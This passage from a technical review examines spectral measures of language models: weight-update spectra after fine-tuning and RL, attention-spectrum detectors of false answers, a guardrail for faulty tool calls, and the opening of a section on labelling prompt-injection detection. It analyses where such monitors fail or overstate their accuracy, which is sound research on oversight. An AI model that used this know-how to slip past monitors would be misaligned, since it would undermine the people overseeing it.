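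For most of these models, the diagonal part made up at most about 1% of the update's squared size, and removing a random part of the same size also did little damage. The test therefore shows that the gains did not need a change in singular values, but not that such changes are harmless in general. In one model with a larger diagonal part, removing it lowered performance by 4.3 points, compared with 15.2 points for a random part of the same size.

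The exception was a small Qwen model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Removing the diagonal part lowered its score by 20.3 points. The word "Wait" appeared 172 times per response instead of 46, as the model kept changing course without reaching a final answer. A specific behavior can therefore depend on changes in singular values, at least after unusually heavy training.

*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for the singular values. After LLaMA3-8B was fine-tuned on commonsense questions, its largest singular values had grown while the rest stayed much the same. This result comes from one fine-tune, and the paper plots the growth without giving its size. The leading directions had also become nearly perpendicular to the original ones, so this paper also reports a large change in direction.

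### Reinforcement learning and the size of the update

Several groups have asked whether one can tell from the spectrum which kind of training a model received. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the relative change in the singular values, ‖σ(after) − σ(before)‖ / ‖σ(before)‖, and how far the leading singular directions rotate. Reinforcement learning left both nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changed both substantially. One of their comparisons was between two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematics scores, one trained by each method. Models trained with DPO and a related preference method to follow instructions resembled the reinforcement learning models.

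Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning from its own answers during reinforcement learning, which keeps each step close to its current behavior and limits how far the weights can move. They argue that the base model's structure then steers these small steps away from its strongest directions.

Small updates barely move the large singular values, even without such steering. Update sizes differ greatly between training methods. Qi and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning followed supervised training, its update was between 0.4% and 17% of the size of the combined update. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Altaf measured a supervised update equal to 9.8% of the size of the weights, compared with 0.4% for DPO and 0.3% for reinforcement learning. Two models with the same mathematics scores can still differ in the size of their updates.

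The share of the update that rescales existing connections is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the update's size. Qi and colleagues could not cleanly separate supervised training from reinforcement learning by that measure. In a controlled comparison starting from the same base model, the two methods produced updates of nearly the same size and direction. A nearly unchanged spectrum is therefore better evidence of a small update than of a particular training method.

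### Measuring an update against noise

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, holds that alignment training mostly teaches a model what style to answer in. In *Timber* (2025), Taiqiang Wu and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the weights of published Llama and Qwen models. They found that the effective rank of the weight matrices was about 85% of the maximum both before and after post-training, and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial.

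Altaf tested that interpretation by taking the same measurements on random numbers, using the difference between two random initialisations of a model as a noise baseline. The stable rank of a random m by n matrix is close to mn/(√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix and about half the maximum for a 4,864 by 896 matrix. A stable rank is therefore hard to interpret without the value for noise of the same shape.

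He computed five rank measures. Besides effective rank and stable rank, they were:

- the threshold count, the number of singular values at least 1% as large as the largest
- the 90% energy rank, the number of directions needed to reach 90% of the sum of squared singular values
- the participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is direction *i*'s share of that sum

Altaf then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words in random order, using about the same number of tokens each time. The table gives each measure as a share of the maximum possible rank.

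| | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Code | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 |
| Scrambled text | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 |
| Base model's weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 |

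The instruction update's threshold count is only 2% below that of noise, but its stable rank is 78% below. The update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. A researcher who reports only the threshold count will conclude that fine-tuning resembles noise, as Altaf says he did at first.

All five measures distinguish training from noise, but none distinguishes instruction tuning from training on Wikipedia or code. In a second model, SmolLM2-360M, stable rank did depend on the kind of text, but instruction tuning still fell between the two ordinary kinds, at 0.025 compared with 0.034 for code and 0.020 for Wikipedia. Repeating these runs with new data samples and random seeds changed the values by at most 0.0003, which is too little to explain the differences.

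Training on scrambled text, which teaches a model little beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated update in both models. Altaf tested whether the update simply pushes the model towards common words, but found the same tendency in other runs, so the result remains unexplained. It does show that a concentrated update can't be taken as a sign that a model has learned something specific.

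His experiment on preferences uses the same text in both training runs. He first ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen model. He then repeated the run with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, which leaves no overall preference to learn.

| | Real preferences | Half swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices on about 190 new pairs | 65% | 51% |
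| Stable rank | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| Effective rank | 0.810 | 0.811 |
| Size of the update | 1.37 | 1.37 |

The updates to a model that had learned the preferences had almost the same spectrum as the updates to a model that performed at chance. This is the clearest null result in the literature on tuning and spectra, but it comes from experiments on one small model with fairly weak preference training.

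The directions did carry some information. Altaf flattened each update into a vector and computed cosines between them. The cosine was 0.084 between two runs on real preferences, and 0.001 between the second of these and the swapped run. Both pairs of runs shared 16% of their training examples, so shared data does not explain the difference. Singular values cannot reflect this difference, because reversing the sign of an update reverses its effect but leaves every singular value unchanged.

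Altaf also measured 13 published pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise, and again it did not distinguish the instruction-tuned models. He also found that the published supervised version of OLMo 2 1B did not descend from the main release of the base model, and the cosine between their weights was 0.00. The difference between these unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the true update, so anyone computing ΔW should first check that the two sets of weights are closely aligned.

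### The same singular values in random directions

Altaf's strongest test of *Timber*'s interpretation used Qwen3-0.6B. He replaced the model's real post-training update with random updates of the same size, matrix by matrix. Some were pure noise, while others had exactly the real update's singular values but random directions. He then measured accuracy on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set.

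| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in the weights' effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | none |
| Base plus noise | 4.1% | 0.50% |
| Base plus real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Base plus real update (the published assistant) | 64.5% | 0.13% |

The effective rank of the weights changed by half a percent or less in every case, whether the update ruined the model or turned it into a working assistant. Across seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, real updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random ones, so post-training is not the same as noise. But effective rank can stay the same whether the change to the model is superficial, deep or destructive. Altaf concludes that this measurement can't show whether post-training is deep, and does not claim that it is.

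The experiment also shows that the singular values of an update do not determine what the update does. Any summary computed from them alone, such as effective rank, stable rank or a power-law exponent, would be the same for the real update and the destructive one.

This experiment leaves open whether singular values are useful for comparing trained models. Training doesn't produce updates with random directions, so a monitor would never have to tell these two cases apart. Singular values could still correlate with behavior among the updates training does produce, because training sets both their directions and their strengths. The swapped preferences are a better test of that possibility, and singular values did not correlate with behavior there. The random-direction experiment also matched the singular values of the updates, not those of the finished models, whose effective ranks changed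 by different amounts.

The gap between 5.8% and 64.5% overstates the contrast, because Altaf gave the base models a prompt with eight worked examples and the assistant its usual chat format. With the worked examples, the base model plus the real update scored 19.9%, partly because 59% of its answers ran past the length limit. Among answers that finished, 42% were correct with the real update and 7% to 8% with random ones. The real update is clearly better in either comparison, but the result covers only one model and one task, which tests arithmetic reasoning rather than instruction following.

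*Timber* also proposes improving models by keeping the strongest directions of the update, as many as the effective rank, and shrinking the rest to a fifth of their strength. On Qwen3-0.6B this keeps 98.9% of the update's squared size, so it changes very little. Altaf found no effect on GSM8K, where accuracy was 62.3% with and without the edit. Multiplying the whole update by about 0.75 raised accuracy to 65.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, *Timber* reports a gain of 5.1 points for this model. Altaf measured a gain of 0.9 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.0, under somewhat different test conditions.

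### Attention graphs in base and tuned models

Besides changing a model's weights, tuning can change how it distributes attention. In *Spectral Archaeology*, Noël compared the average Fiedler value in 6 base and 8 instruction-tuned models. This value is low when a text's attention graph nearly falls into separate parts. It was 0.472 for the base models and 0.383 for the tuned ones, a difference of 0.089 with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.177, which barely excludes zero.

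Differences between model families could easily produce a gap of this size. Noël reports English Fiedler values of about 0.12 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.80 for Llama models. Replacing one Llama-like model with one Qwen-like model in a group of eight would lower the group's average by 0.085. Comparing each tuned model with its own base version would remove this problem. Noël calls the gap "alignment-associated" and does not claim that alignment caused it. The paper's absolute Fiedler values are also unreliable, because its stated formula cannot produce some of them.

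The main finding of *Spectral Archaeology* is that Phi-3-mini's Fiedler value in layer 2 fell from 0.90 to 0.14 when Noël changed English sentences from active to passive. The value barely changed for nine other languages, or in Phi-2 or Phi-4. He attributes the drop to Microsoft's shift from training on code to training for chat, but this is speculative because the Phi models also differ in size and design. The average drop was also much smaller in his length test, at 0.18 for standard sentences.

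To connect these changes to behavior, Noël correlated them with how much difficulty each model had, using ten languages as the data points:

| Model | Correlation | Reported 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | −0.976 | −0.99 to −0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.627 | −0.85 to −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.143 | −0.62 to +0.41 |

A negative correlation means the model had more difficulty in languages where connectivity fell more. The nearly perfect correlation for Phi-3 depends on a single language. In Noël's table of connectivity changes, English is at −0.62 and the other nine languages are between −0.06 and 0. The contrast between English and the rest accounts for 99% of the variation in these changes, so the correlation mostly reflects that Phi-3 had more difficulty with English passives than with passives in other languages. For Qwen, the standard formula for ten data points gives an interval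 from −0.90 to just above 0, which is wider than the reported one. For Llama, there is no detectable relationship.

Noël also tried to reverse the drop in connectivity by adding a vector to the hidden states in layer 2, computed from the average difference between active and passive sentences. In Phi-3 this restored 36% of the lost connectivity and lowered perplexity by 9.5%. In Llama-3B it restored only 1.3% but lowered perplexity by 26.8%, so lower perplexity evidently did not depend on restoring connectivity. He interprets the Llama result as a separate kind of improvement, but the experiment includes no independent way to distinguish it from the improvement in Phi-3.

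### Activation spectra and instruction-following scores

Activations, the vectors a model computes while it runs, also have a spectrum. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) collected the final hidden state of the last token for many texts and computed the covariance matrix of these vectors. Its eigenvalues show how widely the model's representations spread across texts, whereas rank collapse concerns the tokens within one text. The team summarised the eigenvalues as an effective rank, computed from each one's share of the total variance.

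In a family of 8-billion-parameter models based on Llama, supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised this effective rank, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers lowered it. Li and colleagues associate the rise with better performance on data similar to the training data and less robustness elsewhere, and the fall with less varied answers. Post-training thus changes activation spectra in a way that it mostly doesn't change weight spectra. But comparing a few successive training stages can't separate the effect of the spectrum from the effects of anything else that changed between them.

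In another of their experiments, on the base model OLMo-2-7B, removing the ten strongest directions lowered accuracy on science questions only from 97.0% to 96.6%, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%. The directions with the largest eigenvalues therefore contributed almost nothing to the answers, even though they strongly influence any spectral summary.

Two studies of activations suggest that training methods differ in how they change a model. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) finds that supervised training moves the internal structures associated with particular behaviors farther from the base model than reinforcement learning does. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares changes after training with the variation between repeated runs. Supervised training produced a change larger than that variation, but the study could not detect one from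 GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. It cautions that this null result does not measure the size of GRPO's effect.

None of these studies tests whether a spectrum predicts how well a model follows instructions. Jin and colleagues come close, since they report both spectral analyses and scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of words. They did not compare the two, and their hybrid models were tested only on the card game. Their scores for Qwen-2.5-3B during supervised training on reasoning problems show why such a comparison would need care:

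| Checkpoint | IFEval | Safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.2 | 65.9 |
| 200 | 51.8 | 62.7 |
| 600 | 47.3 | 59.6 |
| 1,400 | 44.5 | 59.5 |
| 1,800 | 42.9 | 62.8 |
| 2,400 | 39.4 | 61.8 |

Instruction following, as measured by IFEval, declined at every checkpoint. Any quantity that grows steadily during training, such as the size of the update or the rotation of its directions, would therefore correlate strongly with the IFEval score, even if it were unrelated to instruction following. The same quantity would correlate poorly with the safety score, which fell and then partly recovered.

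After 400 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen-2.5-7B, without supervised training first, the model's safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5, while its IFEval score fell only from 61.4 to 59.0. Some of the safety drop may come from badly formatted answers, since the model also scored below chance on a multiple-choice science test. If the singular values stayed as stable as Zhu and colleagues found in other models trained this way, a monitor based on them would not have detected the drop.

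## Detecting false answers and faulty tool calls

Researchers have tested attention spectra on false answers more than on any other behavior, with the aim of flagging individual answers. Most of the evidence comes from two lines of work. Binkowski and colleagues train probes on the attention matrices behind answers to quiz-style questions. Noël, in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, sets thresholds on graph measures of the calls that models send to software tools.

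### Training a probe on attention matrices

Binkowski and colleagues named their 2025 detector LapEigvals. They built and tested it in five steps:

1. A model answers a set of questions, and the researchers save every head's attention matrix over the whole text, prompt and answer together.
2. For each head, they compute the eigenvalues of the column-normalised Laplacian and keep the largest *k*. Each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its self-attention.
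3. They join the numbers from all heads into one list per answer and compress it to 512 numbers.
4. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each answer with a reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or refused. The researchers discard the refusals.
5. They train a logistic regression on 80% of the answers and compute its AUROC on the other 20%. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

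They used three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5) and six question sets. For comparison, they tested three detectors that use only self-attention. The first is LLM-Check's log-determinant score, which needs no training. The second gives a trained probe the average log self-attention of each head separately. The third gives a probe the largest eigenvalues of the attention matrix itself, which are the largest self-attention values. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on four of the question sets:

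| Features | TriviaQA | CoQA | SQuADv2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant score, untrained | 0.532 | 0.493 | 0.538 | 0.541 |
| Log-determinants per head, trained | 0.842 | 0.769 | 0.748 | 0.814 |
| Plain eigenvalues, trained | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues, trained | 0.889 | 0.830 | 0.791 | 0.829 |

Most of the improvement on TriviaQA comes from training a probe that can weight each head separately, which raised the log-determinant score from 0.532 to 0.842. Switching to the Laplacian added another 0.047. Using up to 100 plain eigenvalues per head did no better on TriviaQA than using a single average per head.

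LapEigvals had the highest AUROC in 14 of 18 cases across all models and question sets. Three of the four exceptions were on TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions. With so few examples, a probe can memorise its training data. For Phi-3.5, the probe on plain eigenvalues scored 0.998 on the TruthfulQA answers it was trained on and 0.802 on new ones.

The signal is spread over many layers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered TriviaQA questions at a low temperature, which makes its word choices less random, LapEigvals reached an AUROC of 0.872 using all layers and 0.780 using the best single layer. The wording of the prompt mattered little, with AUROCs between 0.882 and 0.895 across four prompts.

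Two details of the method favour LapEigvals. Binkowski and colleagues tried five values of *k* and reported the best result, without describing a separate validation set for the choice. This probably inflates the figures only slightly, since the AUROC of LapEigvals changed little with *k*. Their initial argument for the Laplacian was that its eigenvalues differed significantly between right and wrong TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B in 91% of heads, compared with 80% for the log-determinant. But they counted each of a head's ten largest eigenvalues as a separate example, which gave the Laplacian test ten times as many data points and made a difference of the same size more likely to be significant.

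### Applying the probe to other questions

A detector in use will meet questions unlike those in its training data. Binkowski and colleagues simulated this by training a probe on one question set and testing it on another. The results for LapEigvals on Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Tested on | Trained on the same set | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.827 | 0.818 | 0.529 |
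| SQuADv2 | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.569 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.552 |
| CoQA | 0.830 | 0.702 | 0.590 |
| TriviaQA | 0.889 | – | 0.631 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.829 | 0.522 | – |

The TriviaQA probe's performance dropped only slightly on NQ-Open, which consists of questions people typed into Google. It dropped more on CoQA, where the questions form a conversation about a passage, and was close to chance on TruthfulQA. Plain eigenvalues did somewhat better on TruthfulQA, scoring 0.616.

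Binkowski and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's small size or its imbalance between right and wrong answers may explain the low AUROC of 0.522. Imbalance in the test set can't explain it, because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. Size is part of the problem. With at most 163 answers in the test set, the figure could be off by about 0.1 in either direction, but even 0.62 would be a poor result.

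Another possible explanation is the type of error. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, which a model may repeat as confidently as true statements. If the TriviaQA probe learned to detect uncertainty, it would miss these errors. Binkowski and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it matters for safety because people are more likely to believe a confident false answer.

The probe also can't be moved to a model with a different number of layers or heads, since each of its weights applies to a particular head. Each new model needs its own labelled answers for training a probe.

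### Sink scores without the Laplacian

In 2026 Binkowski and colleagues published SinkProbe, which drops the subtraction of self-attention and uses the largest sink scores from each head as the probe's inputs. They tested it on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven question sets, two of them mathematical. They used the same five splits into training and test data for every method.

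SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 cases and beat the Laplacian eigenvalues in 26. The margins were small. On Mistral-Nemo it beat the Laplacian eigenvalues on all seven sets, by 0.007 to 0.029, while the standard deviation across splits ranged from 0.003 to 0.052. As before, the researchers reported the best of several values of *k*. Two detectors that use no eigenvalues also came close. One of them, LookbackLens, compares each new token's attention to the prompt with its attention to the answer so far.

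The evidence supports the simple claim that, in these models, the concentration of attention on a few tokens differs between right and wrong answers. It supports little of the original spectral explanation. The eigenvalues' formula shows that they do not measure bottlenecks, and the result usually improves when self-attention is not subtracted.

Two other papers from 2026 compare Laplacian eigenvalues with other features. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) reports substantially higher AUROCs from two non-spectral features, attention entropy and a per-token score called "outgoingness". *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) replaces the Laplacian with another matrix derived from attention, whose eigenvalues are not simply its diagonal entries. With few eigenvalues per head, this matrix's features often matched or beat the Laplacian's, though the paper does not claim that they are better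 in general. Eigenvalues that are not just diagonal entries may therefore contain useful information, but nobody has shown that a detector needs them.

Binkowski and colleagues also caution that sink scores correlate with false answers, which does not show that sinks cause them. They suggest changing sinks directly, for instance by switching off heads, and checking whether the model makes fewer errors. Until someone does this, a third factor that affects both attention and accuracy, such as question difficulty or answer length, could still explain the correlation.

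### What the untrained score responds to

LLM-Check's log-determinant score is useful for studying such factors, because it is a single number with no trained weights. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, wrote answers with known faults and fed them to Llama-3.1-8B, recording its attention as if it had produced the answers itself. The questions were about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. The table gives the score's AUROC for each type of fault in its most severe form:

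| Fault | Multiplication | History | Word counts | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Answer cut short | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Answer repeated with contradictory numbers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

These figures are optimistic, because Yeats and colleagues picked the best layer for each one. Even so, the score detected irrelevant answers much better than wrong numbers. Combining the subjects lowered its AUROC for wrong numbers to 0.60, because typical scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. A single threshold would therefore mostly separate questions by subject, such as history from arithmetic.

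The results in the last two rows look like an effect of length. Average log self-attention tends to fall as a text grows, so cutting an answer short should raise the score and repeating it should lower it, and both happened. An AUROC near 0 means the score nearly always ranked the self-contradictory answers as more trustworthy than the correct ones.

Yeats and colleagues propose a correction that replaces the number in an answer with six nearby numbers, computes the score for each version, and measures how far the original deviates from the others. All the versions share the same subject and nearly all the same wording. For the smallest errors across all subjects, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.89. It requires six extra runs of the model and a way to locate the exact tokens to check. Locating them is easy for a number in a fixed template but harder in ordinary prose.

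Findings conflict even on whether false answers go with higher or lower values of the untrained score. Yeats and colleagues associate false answers with higher self-attention, while Binkowski and colleagues and *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* associate them with lower self-attention. The score's AUROC also varies between studies. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA at the same temperature, it was 0.511 in the LapEigvals paper and 0.678 in the SinkProbe paper, which used a different prompt and judge.

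### Weak labels and answer length

Every AUROC depends on which answers are labeled wrong. Many studies have labeled an answer false if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was below 0.3. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one of the model's six words matches, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. ROUGE-L combines these into 0.29, and the correct answer is labeled a hallucination. Longer answers are more likely to get this label, so a detector that only measures length will appear to detect false answers.

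*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation by Janiak and colleagues, compared labels from ROUGE and a GPT-4o-mini judge with human judgments. Three annotators checked 200 of a Mistral model's answers, selected to include many on which the two methods disagreed. When ROUGE marked an answer wrong, the annotators agreed 40% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong. Because the sample included many disputed cases, both methods look worse than they would on ordinary answers.

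Janiak and colleagues then scored existing detectors against both kinds of label. Three of the detectors use the spectrum of hidden states. EigenScore samples ten answers to the same question and computes the eigenvalues of the covariance between their hidden states, which are large when the answers differ in meaning. The other two compute the effective rank or the log-determinant from a single answer. For the Mistral model on NQ-Open, the AUROCs were:

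| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Log-determinant of hidden states | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy also samples ten answers, but groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Effective rank was the best of the five with ROUGE labels and fell well behind semantic entropy with judge labels. Length may explain part of this, because longer answers can reach higher ranks. (The paper reports the fall for perplexity as 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. Measured from the starting value, it is 31%.)

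Janiak and colleagues also found that simple statistics of answer length, such as the mean and standard deviation, matched or beat sophisticated detectors like semantic entropy.

LapEigvals and SinkProbe avoid the worst labelling errors by using a language model as judge. LapEigvals used GPT-4o-mini, which the annotators often contradicted on disputed answers. Random labelling mistakes would lower a detector's AUROC, but mistakes that depend on length or style could raise it. SinkProbe used the newer GPT-4.1 and checked the answers to one set of mathematics problems with a program.

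Neither paper includes answer length among its baselines, so nobody knows how much of the 0.889 a probe given only the token count would achieve. Length or format may explain part of the score, because Binkowski and colleagues found that the strongest sinks were mostly special tokens, spaces, punctuation and markers of the answer's format, and a change in format can change how many of these a text contains. They also discarded answers that were too long or that the judge could not verify. This removed 2,468 of 10,000 answers for Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEvalQA, but a detector in real use would have to handle such answers.

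### The tool-call guardrail

A faulty tool call can do more damage than a wrong trivia answer, since it might transfer money or delete a file. To catch such calls, *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* uses the symmetrised attention graph and four measures per layer: the Fiedler value, smoothness, spectral entropy and the high-frequency energy ratio. Noël tested them on 1,000 tool calls each from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. He does not explain how he decided which calls were wrong.

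Its headline result is that a detector based on smoothness in layer 26 of Llama caught 213 of 217 faulty calls (98.2% recall). Precision was 23.6%, so the detector flagged about 213/0.236 ≈ 903 of the 1,000 calls, including about 690 valid ones, or 88% of all valid calls. Flagging 903 calls at random would catch about 196 of the faulty ones, and flagging every call would catch all 217 with 21.7% precision. The AUROC was 0.541, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

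Of the roughly 97 calls that the feature did not flag, four were faulty. A random selection of that size would include about 21 faulty calls, so the feature contains some information. At best, reviewers could use it to skip a tenth of the calls.

The AUROC of 0.541 is too low to support Noël's interpretation of the result as a "thermodynamic state change" in which the model's attention becomes noise when it errs. Such a change would give valid and faulty calls clearly different values. Llama has the lowest AUROC of the three models when each uses its best set of features, although Noël calls it a "Loud Liar" whose errors are unusually easy to detect. In an appendix, he dismisses perplexity as a trivial detector for Qwen because its recall is nearly perfect and its precision only matches the base rate, but layer-26 smoothness is nearly trivial by the same standard.

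Combinations of five features did much better. The numbers of flagged calls below follow from the reported recall and precision:

| Model and features | Errors caught | Calls flagged, of 1,000 | Valid calls flagged | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer-26 smoothness | 213 of 217 | 903 | 88% | 23.6% | 0.541 |
| Llama, five features chosen for recall | 212 of 217 | 624 | 53% | 34.0% | 0.789 |
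| Llama, five features chosen for AUROC | 171 of 217 | 350 | 23% | 48.9% | 0.845 |
| Qwen, five features chosen for AUROC | 164 of 200 | 289 | 16% | 56.7% | 0.875 |
| Mistral, five features chosen for AUROC | 170 of 207 | 281 | 14% | 60.5% | 0.900 |

The Mistral combination would be useful as a filter for human review because it catches four-fifths of the errors while sending 28% of the calls to a reviewer. Another set of five features flagged 22 of Llama's errors and no valid calls, and Noël suggests automatically rejecting the calls this set flags.

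On financial requests, a detector using three features caught 86.1% of Llama's errors with a precision of 81.0%. It also flagged about 32% of the valid calls. The precision was this high largely because 61.3% of the calls in this test were wrong. With the same recall and false positive rate on the general set, where 21.7% of calls were wrong, precision would be about 43%.

### How the features were chosen

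Noël describes the guardrail as training-free, but choosing its measures, layers, directions and thresholds requires labelled calls. Four measures on 32 layers make 128 features, which can form about 265 million sets of five. Noël says he calibrated on a held-out set of 50 to 100 calls, but his results count every error among the 1,000 calls. He doesn't explain how he searched the combinations or whether he chose and tested them on separate calls.

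By a rough calculation, if all 128 features were independent noise, the best single feature would reach an AUROC of about 0.69 by chance on 100 calls with 22 errors, and the sum of the best five would reach about 0.82. With 1,000 calls and 217 errors, those figures would be about 0.56 and 0.62.

A set of 100 calls is therefore far too small for choosing among so many combinations. But if the reported AUROCs come from all 1,000 calls, as the error counts suggest, luck can't account for 0.845 or 0.900, so the features must carry a real signal. We still don't know how much lower the AUROCs would be on new calls.

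Perplexity, which needs only the model's output probabilities, provides a useful comparison:

| Model | Perplexity | Smoothness in the best layer | Best five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The paper reports an AUROC of 0.28 for perplexity on Qwen and calls this a collapse. But that score means the faulty calls usually had lower perplexity than the valid ones, so treating low perplexity as the sign of a fault gives 0.72. Noël calibrated the direction of his spectral features, and the direction for perplexity should be calibrated too. After that correction, a single spectral measure improves on perplexity by 0.01 to 0.09, even when the best layer is chosen for it. The five-feature sets improve on it by 0.11 to 0.16, though part of that gain may come from the search.

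The thresholds do not carry over to other models or to substantially different tools, so each new setting needs another 50 to 100 labelled calls. Smoothness on Qwen fell from 0.812 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.667 at 1.5, whereas Binkowski and colleagues found that their probes improved at higher temperatures. The two kinds of detector may respond to different things, or errors in tool calls may differ from errors in trivia.

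*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) objects on theoretical grounds that the spectrum of a symmetrised attention matrix does not depend on the direction of attention. The paper wrongly applies this objection to LapEigvals, which never symmetrises its matrices. The objection does apply to the guardrail's Fiedler value.

### Comparison with hidden states

Hidden states are the obvious alternative to attention because a probe can read them without computing a spectrum, but few studies compare the two fairly. LapEigvals and SinkProbe were tested only against other attention-based detectors. Noël compares his recall of 86.1% with a hidden-state probe's 53% to 62%, but the probe's figures come from a separate paper by Healy and colleagues, which used different tool calls. The probe also had a precision of 71% to 86%. Any detector can raise its recall by lowering its threshold, so these figures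 don't show which method is better.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses both hidden states and attention on the same answers. It trains probes on each layer's full hidden state but represents attention by one untrained number per layer, the average entropy of the last answer token's attention. In the LapEigvals study, training alone raised the score of the log-determinant features from 0.532 to 0.842, so an advantage for hidden states in this design would be weak evidence that attention is less informative.

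Some detectors apply spectral methods to hidden states instead of attention. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) describes EigenTrack, which tracks the spectrum of the hidden states as the model writes. At each stage, it computes quantities such as the entropy of the eigenvalues, the gaps between them and their distance from the Marchenko-Pastur curve for random matrices. A small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier values, then classifies the sequence. The aim is to detect an error before it appears in the text. Ettori reports state-of-the-art results, but the same questions about labels, length and transfer apply to this trained classifier as to a probe on attention.

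Semantic entropy, a non-spectral method, groups sampled answers by meaning, whereas EigenScore computes the spectrum of their hidden states. Both methods sample ten answers, so they can be compared directly. With judge labels, *The Illusion of Progress* reports a higher AUROC for semantic entropy than for EigenScore on all three question sets and both models. For Llama on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.832 for semantic entropy and 0.734 for EigenScore.

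The most even-handed comparison of attention and hidden states uses no trained probe. Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025), in *MMD-Flagger*, sample 50 further answers to each question at ten temperatures and measure how far their features are from those of the original answer. A sharp dip in this distance at some temperature counts as a sign of hallucination. The method works with any features, so they tried it with hidden states and with Laplacian eigenvalues on the same multilingual questions. Each kind of feature had four variants, and the best of the four scored as follows:

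| Model | Hidden states | Laplacian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.555 | 0.622 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.569 | 0.620 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.500 | 0.742 |

Laplacian eigenvalues did better on all three models, but a user without labels would not know which variant to choose. The eigenvalues' AUROC ranged from 0.469 to 0.742 across variants and models. On Llama-3.2-3B, simple word embeddings did better than either kind of feature, with an AUROC of 0.637.

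## Detecting prompt injection and jailbreaks

Studies of false answers label the model's answer. Studies of prompt injection and jailbreaks often label the prompt instead, and credit a detector whenever it flags text from a collection of attacks. This doesn't show whether the attack worked. The literature mixes three labels:

| Label | A positive case is | Evidence needed to assign it |
|---|---|---|
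| Attack presence | a prompt from a collection of attacks | the prompt |
| Diversion | an attack that the model followed | the model's answer |
| Susceptibility | a model that attacks often divert | the success rate over many attacks |

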